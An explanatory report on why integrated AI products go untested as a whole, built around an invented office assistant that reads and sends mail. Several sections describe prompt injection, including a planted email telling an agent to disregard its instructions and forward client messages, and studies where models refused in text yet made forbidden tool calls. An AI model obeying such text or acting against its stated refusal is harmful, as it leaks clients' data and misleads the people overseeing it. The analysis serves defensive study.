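# Integrated AI products that neither the model provider nor the application builder tests

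## What is an integrated AI product, and who could test it?

An integrated AI product combines one company's AI model with instructions, software, tools and data from other companies. Examples include customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and talking toys. The arrangement is common because few companies can train a large model themselves. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a guide for UK policymakers, attributes this to the large amount of capital needed to produce and maintain such models. Other companies typically reach one of those models over the internet through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined thirty prominent products that act on a user's behalf and found that nearly all of them run on three families of models: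 OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

The model provider is the company that trains a general-purpose model and offers it to others. The application builder is the company that builds a product on a model it did not train. The deployer is the organisation that uses the product with its own data, settings and permissions, and is sometimes also the builder. Users interact with the combined product, which includes the model, instructions, tools, data, permissions and surrounding software.

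The model provider tends to test its model, and the application builder may test the features it added, but the product can reach users before anyone has tested it as a whole.

### An office assistant and its layers

In an invented example, a firm of eight people sells an office assistant to small businesses, including an accountancy practice. The assistant runs on a large provider's model. It reads the practice's mail and calendar, answers questions about them and can send messages in the practice's name. The firm is the application builder and the practice is the deployer.

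Suppose a partner at the practice types a request to move Thursday's meeting with a client and let the client know. The builder's software puts the request after a page of standing instructions, adds a list of available tools, and sends everything to the provider. The model returns text that names the calendar search tool and gives the search terms. The builder's software runs the search, adds the result to the text so far, and calls the model again. After a few rounds, the model returns a call to the messaging tool, with an address and a draft. The software checks whether the practice allows sending without approval, then either sends the message or holds it until someone clicks to approve it.

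The model only takes in and produces text, and it never accesses the mailbox directly. Any effect on the world comes from other software acting on that text. Seven layers are involved, and they do not all belong to the same people.

| Layer | In the office assistant | Who controls it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that answers each request | The provider | The provider; the builder sees only what goes in and what comes out |
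| Instructions | Standing text on tasks, tone and limits | The builder | The builder; the text passes through the provider's servers, where nobody need read it |
| Scaffold | Software that calls the model, keeps memory and passes on tool calls | The builder | The builder |
| Tools | Functions for searching mail, reading the calendar and sending messages | The builder, or an outside supplier | Whoever wrote them |
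| Data | The practice's mail and calendar | The practice, and anyone who writes to it | The practice; parts of it pass through the builder's and the provider's systems |
| Permissions | Whether the assistant may send without approval | The builder sets the defaults and the practice can change them | The practice and usually the builder |
| Host software | The mail service and the browser in which the assistant runs | Other companies | Those companies; everyone else sees only how it behaves |

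The data row differs from the others because some of the data can come from strangers who have no contract with any of the parties. Anyone who knows the practice's email address can add text to the material the assistant works from by sending an email.

No party in the table can see every row. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes how each party in such a chain can generally see and control only the parts it manages itself. Breeze, a product from the software company HubSpot, has the same split. It lets business customers set up their own agents on OpenAI's models, and Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product of platform and customer. HubSpot cannot foresee every way its customers will use an agent, and the customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. How much information the parties should share is also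 unsettled. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still asking the industry, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), what documentation from model developers would help downstream companies assess their own systems.

Writers divide the layers differently. "Harness" is a common synonym for scaffold, though some people count the instructions as part of it. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, uses "AI system" for the deployed bundle of model, harness and application that a user encounters, which is close to "combined product" as used here. The table's finer division is useful because instructions and permissions are easy to group together, but different parties can control them.

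### Agents, tools and prompt injection

The office assistant is an agent, an AI product that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps with limited human direction. A tool is a function that a model can call to fetch information or to act, for example by sending mail or deleting a file. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* distinguishes agents from simple chatbots by their loop, in which an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs a person's input. Official definitions also include the software around the model. NIST defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from six national cyber agencies, adds external data sources, memory and planning workflows.

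The builder of the office assistant could write its own calendar tool or plug in someone else's through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data that Anthropic created in 2024. Before MCP, every new data source needed its own custom connection, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security guide by the US National Security Agency, describes the path that a request follows under the standard, whatever the tool. The model writes a structured request, a client library in the application turns it into an MCP message, and a program called an MCP server matches the message to a tool, which does the work and returns the result. By July 2026, developers were downloading the main MCP software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol project's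 release announcement (2026). Automated rebuilds inflate such figures, so this isn't a count of products, but it suggests that attaching outside tools to a model has become common.

Prompt injection is text from an outside source that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. The builder's instructions, the partner's request and the body of a stranger's mail all reach the model as text. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) wrote in March that models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones that an attacker has planted in a web page, a mail or a calendar entry. Anthropic gives an example that fits the office assistant, in which an agent searching an inbox finds a mail telling it to disregard its earlier instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address. A vulnerable model might comply. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such attacks, monitors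 live traffic for them and has outside testers try to get through. It concedes that these measures are no guarantee, and asks customers to think carefully about which tools, data and permissions they give an agent. For the office assistant, the builder and the accountancy practice make those choices.

### Testing the model, a feature or the whole product

A model-level evaluation tests the model by itself or in the provider's own standard set-up. For example, the provider might give the model a thousand documents that each contain a planted command and measure how often it obeys. The provider can run this test before the office assistant exists, and the result has some bearing on every product that uses the model.

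The builder's tests of single features are more like ordinary software testing. For example, the builder can check without calling the model whether the calendar tool still returns the right meetings in the week the clocks change.

A system-level evaluation tests the combined product in the configuration that users will meet, or a close copy of it. For the office assistant, the tester might fill a mailbox with invented client correspondence, add a stranger's email containing a planted command, and ask the assistant to summarise the morning's post. The tester would then check the outbox to see whether any client's papers had been sent, since the assistant may produce a good summary either way. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly distinguishes the outcome of an agent test, which is the final state of the environment (for instance, whether the calendar invitation went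 out), from a model's statement that it has booked something.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) presents a choice between measuring the complete system as deployed and measuring the differences that come from the underlying model. Someone deciding which model to rent has good reason to want the second measurement. But the accountancy practice is not renting a model, so it has more reason to want results for the complete system. A model that follows one planted command in a hundred might do little damage in a product that only drafts text, but a great deal in one that sends email unprompted. Liu concludes that an evaluation of a deployed agent should cover the model together with its tools, memory, permissions and control software.

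A configuration here means a particular choice of model version, instructions, tools, data and permissions, and a system-level result applies only to the configuration tested. Two customers of the same builder can easily have different configurations. In Anthropic's own apps, for example, users can set each action to always run, wait for approval or never run, so one person might let the model read a calendar freely but require approval for every invitation. If the builder tested the office assistant with approval switched on and the practice switches it off, the practice is using a configuration that the builder did not test. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) proposes that researchers who make claims about a model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as people intend) should state which deployed configurations their evidence covers.

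Configurations can also change even if no one at the practice edits a setting. The model provider may replace the model version, or an outside supplier may alter a tool. The NSA warns that a connected MCP server can often gain new capabilities or access to new data without being approved again and without users knowing.

The builder is best placed to run a system-level test. It has the instructions, the scaffold and the tools, and it can call the model and create a fake mailbox. It lacks its customers' real mail and settings, and a firm of eight people may also lack the skill. Brown cautions that small suppliers at the customer's end of the chain will not always have the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. The practice has the real mail and settings, but probably nobody who has ever written a prompt injection. The provider may well employ people who write them, but it would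 need a working copy of the assistant, and then a copy of every other builder's product. An outside tester could buy a subscription and test the assistant by sending it mail.

To do this, they need permission to run the product and a way to check what it did, but none of them needs to see inside the model. Explaining a failure is harder than catching one. Neumann and Singh point out that audits of a finished application can show that something went wrong without revealing which component or combination of components caused it.

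### What would show that nobody tested a product?

To establish that nobody tested the combined product, an investigator would need records or statements covering everyone who had the chance: the builder, the provider, the practice and anyone they hired. A failure in use is not enough evidence, because tests cover a limited number of situations and even a careful tester can miss the one that matters. A statement from the provider that it never tried the office assistant is not enough either, because the builder may have tested it or paid a contractor to.

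Evidence that strong sometimes exists, when a party to the product admits that no test took place or when a regulator, a court or an independent inquiry finds that none did. The scope of the statement still matters, because "we did not test it with children" leaves open whether the product was tested in other ways.

Far more often, an outsider can establish only that nobody has published a test. The usual place to look is a system card, a company's report on how it tested a model or product and what the tests found. If the office assistant has no system card, the builder may have tested it thoroughly and kept the results private, or may not have tested it at all. Private testing is plausible. Neumann and Singh take it as routine that developers check applications for security and safety failures before release, and Anthropic writes that companies do test their own agent systems, each by its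 own methods and without independent verification. Staufer and colleagues handled this uncertainty by recording "None found" where they found no public information and "None" only where they had confirmed an absence. They acknowledge that a survey of public documents can miss internal evaluations.

In other cases somebody tested the product, but the test did not cover the failure. The builder might have spent a week checking that the assistant never sends a message to the wrong client, but never tried an email containing a planted command. Or it might have tried planted commands in email but forgotten that calendar invitations also carry text from strangers. Calling such a product untested would be wrong and unfair to the builder, though the distinction may do little to help a practice that has lost control of its client files.

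Most of the public evidence on integrated products shows either that nobody has published a test or that an existing test missed the failure. Proof that no test took place is rarer, partly because companies have little reason to announce that they didn't test. The later sections label each case according to its evidence: no test made, no test published, or a test that did not cover the failure.

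## Why do tests of the parts not cover the whole?

A product can fail even when every part works, because some failures depend on how the parts are connected. In the office assistant, such a failure requires only the model, the tool that reads mail and the tool that sends it.

### A stranger's email and three working parts

Suppose that each part passes its own test. The provider asks the model in chat to help steal a firm's client files, and the model refuses. The builder confirms that the mail connector fetches the right messages and that the send function delivers a given text to a given address.

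A stranger then sends the accountancy practice an email that includes an instruction to forward recent client correspondence to an outside address. The next morning, the partner asks the assistant to summarise the new emails. The connector fetches the stranger's email with the rest, as it should, because the practice would lose new clients if it never saw mail from unknown senders. The model may treat the planted instruction as part of its task. If so, it calls the send tool, which delivers the message as it did in its test.

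None of the three tests gave a wrong result. The refusal test used an openly harmful request, but the partner asked for something harmless, and forwarding mail is ordinary office work. The connector test checked only whether the messages arrived. The practice needs to keep a stranger's text from determining where client data goes. This requirement applies to the whole path from the inbox to the outbox, so it is easy to leave out of the specification for any one part.

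Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes the general form of this problem in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He writes that an agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could control, and a way to communicate with the outside. The office assistant has all three, and the mailbox alone supplies the first two. The third can be less obvious than a send button, since any tool that makes a web request can send data out.

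Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this weakness by June 2025. He writes that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But each fix protects only one product. A customer who connects one supplier's mail tool to another supplier's web tool creates a new combination that neither supplier may know about. Willison advises such customers to avoid combining all three ingredients. The accountancy practice could do this by having the assistant draft messages and a person send them, though this would be less convenient.

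Willison gives no success rate for these attacks, and the rate will differ between models. Even a low rate could be a problem for the practice, because a stranger can send as many emails as they like.

### The cascade

Neumann and Singh describe a more general version of the problem, the "cascade", in which components act on one another's inputs and outputs and their effects accumulate. They sort the effects a component can have on data or on a model's behaviour into five kinds of transformation. The examples in the last column are invented.

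| Transformation | What it does | Example in the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentative | Adds information or abilities | The mail connector and the calendar search |
| Behavioural | Changes how the model processes information | The builder's standing instructions |
| End-user contextual | Brings in information about the individual user | The partner's saved preferences and past conversations |
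| Restrictive | Removes or suppresses inputs or outputs | A filter that blocks messages containing bank details |
| Presentational | Changes the format or organisation of the output | A rule that summaries must fit in three lines |

One transformation can undo another even though both work as intended. Suppose the practice requires approval before any message goes out, and the approval screen shows a three-line summary of the message. If the summary leaves out the recipient's address, the partner could approve a message she would have stopped had she seen the address. Both parts would still pass their own tests, because the summaries are short and readable and the approval step holds every message until someone clicks.

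Neumann and Singh give the example of a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. A model then writes a therapeutic response, and the company ends up with a formal report about what may have been a moment of stress. Each component's output is reasonable given its input.

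The cascade is hard to manage because no single party sees or controls all the components. The provider sets the model's basic limits, the builder adds instructions for its business, and the user adds preferences. Some of these settings override others. A safeguard that depends on two parties can fail when one of them changes something for an unrelated reason, and it may be unclear who should repair it.

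They argue that current audits tend to miss these interactions, whether they test one component or the finished application. An audit of a component usually changes that component and holds the others fixed, which isolates its effect but leaves out combinations. An audit of the finished application can catch a combined failure, but developers usually test the uses they had in mind, and some components only become active under particular conditions. Agents are harder to audit because they may choose their tools during the task, so the chain of components can differ between runs.

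The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not measure how often cascades cause harm. According to the paper, some components are still separate enough to audit individually. Experiments are needed to show how much a model's surroundings matter in practice.

### Counting configurations

Even a small product can have more configurations than anyone is likely to test. Suppose the builder of the office assistant offers eight optional tools and a choice of three models. Each tool is either on or off, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible sets of tools. With three models, this gives

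2^8 × 3 = 768 configurations.

A ninth tool would double the number of configurations to 1,536. If customers could set each of the eight tools to "off", "on with approval" or "on without approval", there would be 3^8 × 3 = 19,683. These figures assume that the instructions and model versions never change.

Many of the differences will be unimportant. A currency converter probably doesn't affect how the assistant handles the calendar. But the mail problem depends on a combination of tools, and tests of single tools don't cover combinations. Suppose that three of the eight tools read private data, two bring in text from strangers, and three can send information out. A set of tools is exposed if it includes at least one of each type. There are 2^3 − 1 = 7 ways to include at least one tool that reads private data, 2^2 − 1 = 3 ways for tools that bring in outside text, and 7 ways for tools that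 send information out. So 7 × 3 × 7 = 147 of the 256 possible sets are exposed, or 57%.

If the builder tested the tools one at a time, it would cover eight of the 256 sets and none of the 147 exposed ones. Testing all 28 pairs would also miss all 147, because the combination takes three tools in this example. A real mail tool often does two or three of these jobs by itself, which makes the combination easier to find but also more common.

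### Adding documents

Several research groups have kept a model fixed and changed what surrounds it, often by giving it documents to read. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection for relevant documents and adds them to the user's question before the model answers. Companies use RAG to make answers more accurate and current, but a safe model reading safe documents can still give unsafe answers.

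An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested this assumption in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, a study for the financial data company Bloomberg. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without documents and then with five Wikipedia paragraphs found by a search for each question. An automatic classifier judged the answers. Eight of the eleven models gave markedly more unsafe answers with documents. For Meta's Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of risk categories in which it gave them rose from seven to all sixteen in the study.

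Harmful documents explain only a small part of the increase. About 95% of the sets of paragraphs contained no harmful answer, yet Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time when it received one of these safe sets. Sometimes it put harmless information to harmful use, such as using a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS to give advice on evading pursuit. At other times it added harmful details from its own training, despite an instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that requests to summarise sources do not resemble the situations in which developers train models to refuse, but they did not test this.

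To separate the possible causes, a later study, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), gave 346 harmful questions to five fairly small open models under four conditions: no documents, documents that contained the harmful answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and unrelated documents. All five models gave the most harmful responses when the documents contained the answer. When the documents were only on the same topic, three models were roughly at or below their no-document level, a fourth was slightly above it, and only Qwen-2.5-7B was clearly more harmful. The finding that safe documents can lead to unsafe answers therefore seems to hold for only some models.

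Every model gave its safest results with unrelated documents, partly because the models replied that the documents did not contain the information, which is different from being unwilling to help. So a product whose search often returns the wrong pages might look safe in a test, then become less safe once the builder improves the search.

### Adding tools

Giving a model tools has produced larger changes. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports an experiment by Kumar and colleagues with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Harmful requests succeeded 12% of the time in chat. When the same model controlled a web browser, 74% succeeded with a direct request and 100% with a combination of attack methods. The survey also describes a web agent that did not refuse 46.6% of a set of malicious tasks, although its underlying model refused all of them in chat. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these percentages are weak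 evidence about current agents.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 17,420 runs. The models had simulated tools for work in fields such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals, and most runs included an attempt to get them to misuse those tools. The researchers scored the text and the tool calls separately. In some runs, the model refused in its text but made the forbidden tool call anyway. With instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 gave a safe written refusal in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them. Someone who read only the final replies would have counted all 266 runs as safe.

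The scoring was strict because, in most of the fields, it counted any call to a tool that could read sensitive data as forbidden, even if a permission check in a real product would have stopped it. In some runs, the model may also have made the call before refusing. The result still matters for the office assistant, since a later refusal would not bring back an email it had already sent.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the change from chat to tools more directly. They gave five open models matched versions of the same requests, with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, 10% to 52%, depending on the model, led to an unsafe tool call in the version with tools. Those versions also named the specific tools to use, so the difference reflects the wording as well as the presence of the tools. The set-up had no planning software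 or memory, and products with more elaborate scaffolds could behave differently.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. Earlier research had linked refusal to a particular pattern of internal activity. In four of the five models this pattern was weaker when tools were present, and in all five a weaker pattern predicted unsafe calls. But when the researchers restored the pattern to its level in chat, most of the models still made the majority of their unsafe calls. Where the change helped, it mainly stopped the model from calling tools at all. The weaker pattern therefore explains only part of the difference.

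### Changing the scaffold

The scaffold can also affect results when the questions stay the same. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models from February 2026 on four sets of questions, about bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user's opinions, and refusing the right requests. The models answered directly and through three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored responses. In the first scaffold, the model could reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator. In the second, another call to the same model criticised the first answer, and the model could then revise it. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into smaller ones, had the model answer them separately, and combined the answers.

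| Set-up | Responses scored as safe |
|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% |
| Reasoning steps and simple tools | 75.1% |
| Critic | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% |

The first two scaffolds made almost no difference on average. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 percentage points, but the models had not necessarily become less safe. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the splitting step usually dropped the answer options before passing on the smaller questions. When Gringras put the options back in a follow-up test with five models, four of them recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, and Llama 4 recovered none.

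Part of the effect therefore comes from a problem with the test, but a similar fault could matter in a product. If the partner asks the office assistant to go through the post but not reply to anyone, a scaffold that splits the request might pass on only the first instruction. A test of the model with the full request would not reveal this fault.

The averages also hide large differences between models. On the flattery questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A builder who tested the scaffold with only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. Gringras used general designs rather than finished products, and none of the four sets of questions tested prompt injection. The small average effects therefore do not show that these scaffolds are safe for an assistant that reads mail from strangers.

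### Surroundings that make a product safer

The software around a model can also reduce harm. The critic in Gringras's study raised the truthfulness score from 83.5% to 87.6%, but it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage contained the answer.

A few sentences of instructions can have a much larger effect. Cartagena and Teixeira compared neutral instructions with a version that told the model to check that each action was authorised, to avoid sensitive personal data unless it had permission, and to explain any refusal. The second version raised the share of runs without a forbidden tool call for all six models, for example from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gupta and colleagues found that similar wording helped some models far more than others. Among requests that a model had refused in chat, the share that led to unsafe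 tool calls fell from 25% to 3% for Google's Gemma 3, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral-7B.

Ordinary software can make a product safer without changing the model's behaviour. Cartagena and Teixeira added a program that blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal details from the results of permitted ones. Under neutral instructions, the share of runs in which a model made a forbidden call and then revealed personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. The improvement came entirely from the surrounding software, so a test of the model alone would have missed it.

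Attacks that work on the model do not always work on the product either. An and colleagues used an automated method to find phrases that made Llama-3-8B answer harmful questions when it had no documents. Most of these phrases stopped working once the model received documents. Phrases that the researchers had developed with documents present worked better. A builder who tests a RAG product only with attacks designed for the model alone could therefore find few problems and miss the attacks that would work.

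### Model updates

When a provider replaces the model version, the product's behaviour can change even if the builder's code stays the same. Earlier test results may then no longer describe the product customers are using.

The Bloomberg study included two versions of the same model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the newer one was less safe. The share of unsafe answers to harmful questions rose from 8.7% in version 0.2 to 20.5% in version 0.3 without documents, and from 19.9% to 35.0% with safe documents. A builder who had tested version 0.2 with safe documents and accepted a rate of about one in five would have had a rate of more than one in three after the update. Updates can also make a product safer, but the builder cannot know whether they did without testing again.

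It is not always obvious which version of a model is answering. Gringras reached one of the six models under the name "mistral-large-latest", which suggests that the name always points to the newest release. He also had to discard 2,000 responses meant to come from Gemini 3 Pro because Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them. A researcher can catch such a mismatch by keeping detailed records, but a small firm would probably miss it if it checks only whether the assistant still replies.

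Switching models can reverse the effect of an instruction. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, wording that encouraged tool use made five of the six models less safe. For the sixth, DeepSeek V3.2, it raised the share of runs without a forbidden call from 21% to 50%, mainly because the model used its tools less often. If a builder had kept this instruction when switching from DeepSeek to one of the other models, the wording could have made the product less safe.

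Some products may also be safe because of a weakness that an update could remove. In the Bloomberg study, Gemma-7B seemed almost unaffected by documents. An and colleagues found that it was simply bad at using them, and it wrongly refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the text. A version that used documents better could lose this protection, though not necessarily. Among the five models that Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested, those better at finding harmless answers in documents tended to give fewer correct answers to harmful questions.

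### What model-level results still predict

A builder can still learn a good deal about a product by testing its model well, because the model determines much of how the product behaves. An and colleagues found that the models' safety ranking stayed mostly the same after they added documents, and the three least safe models kept their exact order. They concluded that the safest model without documents will probably be the safest with them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found partial support for this. The two safest of their five models kept their places, but Qwen-2.5-7B fell from third to last when the documents contained the answer or covered the same topic. In Gringras's study, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in scores, compared with 15.1% for the choice of test questions.

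A similar argument concerns what models can do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, examine how tools and scaffolds extend a model's capabilities. One example is Google's Big Sleep, which combined a model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger and discovered a previously unknown software vulnerability. They write that providers try to anticipate such gains but cannot predict every way people will use their models. They consider the objection that the underlying model still limits what any scaffold can achieve, and accept that most products do not meaningfully extend the frontier of capability. They conclude that governance of models needs to be complemented, not replaced.

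For these reasons, model-level results are useful for choosing a model but less useful for estimating how safe the product will be. In the Bloomberg study, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the harmful questions without documents. With safe documents, the rates rose to 7.8%, 7.9% and 0.7%. A builder who compared only the scores without documents would have had no reason to prefer Claude, although the two Llama models were about eleven times as likely as Claude to give an unsafe answer with documents.

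Limits on capability are even less reassuring for the office assistant. To leak a client's papers, the model only needs to read an email, find some files and write a message, and any model good enough for the product can do all three.

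## Why does each company leave the testing to the other?

The model provider and the application builder can each have sensible reasons not to test the combined product. Each lacks information the other has, and each would pay the full cost of a test but share the benefit. Each may also believe the other has already tested it. Interviews with developers support parts of this explanation, and an economic model shows how safety can suffer even when both companies earn more from a safer product.

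### What each company can see

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see along its own supply chain. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but not much more. In the office assistant example, the model provider may not know that the product handles an accountancy practice's mail or can send messages without approval, and the builder usually knows little about how the provider trained and tested the model.

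A good risk assessment needs both kinds of knowledge, but Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no company has enough of both. They suggest providers could ask customers what they are building and monitor how they use the service, but this would let providers see only a step or two further.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the company that finally uses an AI system may not know its risks. Suppliers withhold some knowledge, most likely for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. And some risks come from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies, so they appear only once the system is in use. Sharing documents would help with the first problem, but much less with the other two. For example, the provider can warn all its customers about prompt injection, but it cannot tell the accountancy practice whether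 this assistant's mail and send tools let an attack through.

A provider with thousands of business customers could hardly study each product by hand. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) identifies about 9,700 organisations in more than 13,000 public documents. That figure includes investors, chip makers and public bodies, so it is not a count of builders, and it omits private deals.

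A lack of information does not fully explain why these products go untested. The accountability horizon makes it harder to decide what to test, but the builder can still run its own assistant without seeing inside the model.

### How engineers see their own responsibility

Shortly before the release of ChatGPT, Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects (*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, 2022). The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but they saw preventing it as someone else's job, almost always someone outside their own team.

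The engineers' reasons depended partly on how far they were from the finished product. One who worked far from any user compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment, who cannot stop a customer from using the pipe for gun barrels. Another built machine-translation demonstrations from existing open-source components. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because he had not written it, and he expected the next engineer to know about biased translations. In his view, "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A technical lead at a virtual-reality company worked much closer to users but was glad that program managers dealt with them so that engineers did not have to.

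Widder and Nafus connect these attitudes to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts that people can use without knowing how they work. Modularity is good engineering, and a firm of eight people could not build an office assistant without it. But it also encourages engineers to think they are responsible only for their own part. The stranger's email in the office assistant causes trouble through the way the parts interact, which is not clearly anyone's responsibility.

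The same thing can happen inside one company. One interviewee said his working week included no time for thinking about responsible AI, and nobody above him had told him to worry about it. At another company, engineers often filled in the ethics assessments. A researcher there who talked to customers thought he might do them better, but that was not his role. *No One to Blame* (2026), a review of research on AI accountability, describes responsibility becoming diluted among teams within an organisation as well as between organisations.

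These interviews help explain how engineers reason, but are weaker evidence about today's products. Widder and Nafus asked about harm in general rather than system-level tests, and most builders had not yet connected language models to mailboxes when they did the interviews.

More recently, *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 developers who build software on models trained by others, and a survey of another 86. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees described testing for AI failures, but the quality of their tests varied a great deal. Some tried a few randomly chosen questions and read the answers, while others combined automated scoring with human review. One admitted that he had ended up dealing with the problems he could see and not the ones he hadn't expected.

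Many of the obstacles were practical. In the survey, more than 80% agreed that a shortage of staff made it hard to deal with AI failures, and 74% said the same about a shortage of money and time. About 85% agreed that suitable benchmarks and evaluation methods were lacking. One interviewee worked for a small company with a limited budget, and another had no safety specialist to consult. The firm behind the office assistant would probably have the same problems.

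Of the developers surveyed, 16% gave a low priority to testing for failures in the model's own behaviour, such as harmful or unreliable output. For misuse and exploitation, the category closest to a stranger's planted email, the figure was 27%.

Gao and colleagues recruited most of their interviewees through Hugging Face, a website where developers download models to run or adapt themselves. These developers may know more about their models than builders who use one through an API. The researchers also did not ask interviewees whether they had tested the complete product in the configuration users would get. The study shows that builders do some testing and lack the resources for more, but not how often the combined product goes untested.

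### Believing that the other company has tested it

Half of the 16 interviewees relied on the companies that supplied their models, data or services to prevent failures. One observed that many people choose Meta's models and added, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". Some of this reliance is reasonable, because a safer model usually makes a safer product. It becomes a problem when a builder treats the provider's test of the model as a test of the product.

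This belief can stop a test that would otherwise be worth its cost. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system-level test of the office assistant costs $5,000. The builder thinks there is a 40% chance of a serious flaw, which would cost it $20,000 if nobody found it before release. If the builder is sure that nobody else has looked, the test is worth 0.4 × $20,000 = $8,000, and the builder should run it. But if the builder thinks there is a 50% chance that the provider has already checked for this flaw and fixed it, the test is worth only $4,000, which is less than it costs, so the builder will skip it.

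The provider may reason the same way about the builder, in which case both would skip the test and the 40% chance of a flaw would remain. Neither company would have been reckless, given what it believed. The builder would decide differently if the provider reliably told it that the product had not been tested, but neither company has much reason to tell the other this.

A company has less reason to pay for testing if it expects to be able to blame the other when something goes wrong. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment. The builder can blame a change in the provider's model, and the provider can blame the way the builder integrated the model. Without good records from both sides, it is difficult to show who is right, and a person who was harmed may be sent from one support desk to another.

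Cobbe and colleagues note that providers typically offer standard terms and disclaim legal accountability for what happens through their services. Hopkins and colleagues add that builders have little power to negotiate, because only a few companies can supply the largest models. These terms leave the risk with the builder, which should give it more reason to test, but the builder can try to pass the risk on too. One developer in Gao and colleagues' study described disclaimers in the documentation as a way to avoid responsibility for failures.

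Tools that make testing easier for builders could also lead providers to test less. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing applications built on language models, warns that it may inadvertently shift the burden of evaluation away from model developers. Its tests are meant to complement the provider's, not replace them. Whether a provider would cut back depends on what it gains from its own safety work, which economists can model.

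### Paying the whole cost for part of the benefit

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses this problem as a game between a provider and a builder. In the simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero. The provider brings it to b0, and the builder then raises it to b1. Buyers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is r·b1. The provider receives a share d of this, and the builder receives the rest.

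Each company pays for its own safety work. The cost grows with the square of the improvement, so every further step is more expensive than the last. The numbers c0 and c1 set how expensive the work is for each company:

Provider's payoff = d·r·b1 − c0·b0²

Builder's payoff = (1 − d)·r·b1 − c1·(b1 − b0)²

To solve the game, start with the builder, which moves last and already knows b0. One more unit of safety earns it (1 − d)·r and costs it 2·c1·(b1 − b0). It stops when these are equal, which gives

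b1 = b0 + (1 − d)·r/(2·c1).

The provider can predict this. The builder always adds the same amount, whatever b0 is, so each unit of safety from the provider raises the final level by one unit. That unit earns the provider d·r and costs it 2·c0·b0. Setting these equal gives

b0 = d·r/(2·c0).

Now suppose r = 2, the companies split the revenue equally (d = 1/2), and c0 = c1 = 1/2. The provider brings safety to 1 and the builder raises it to 2. Each company receives 1 × 2 = 2 in revenue and spends 1/2 × 1² = 0.5, for a payoff of 1.5.

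A single company that did all the work and kept all the revenue would earn 2 instead of 1 from each unit, so it would do twice as much work at each stage and reach a safety level of 4. Its total payoff would be 4, compared with 3 for the two separate companies. Separate companies choose less safety because each weighs the full cost of its work against only half of the revenue it creates.

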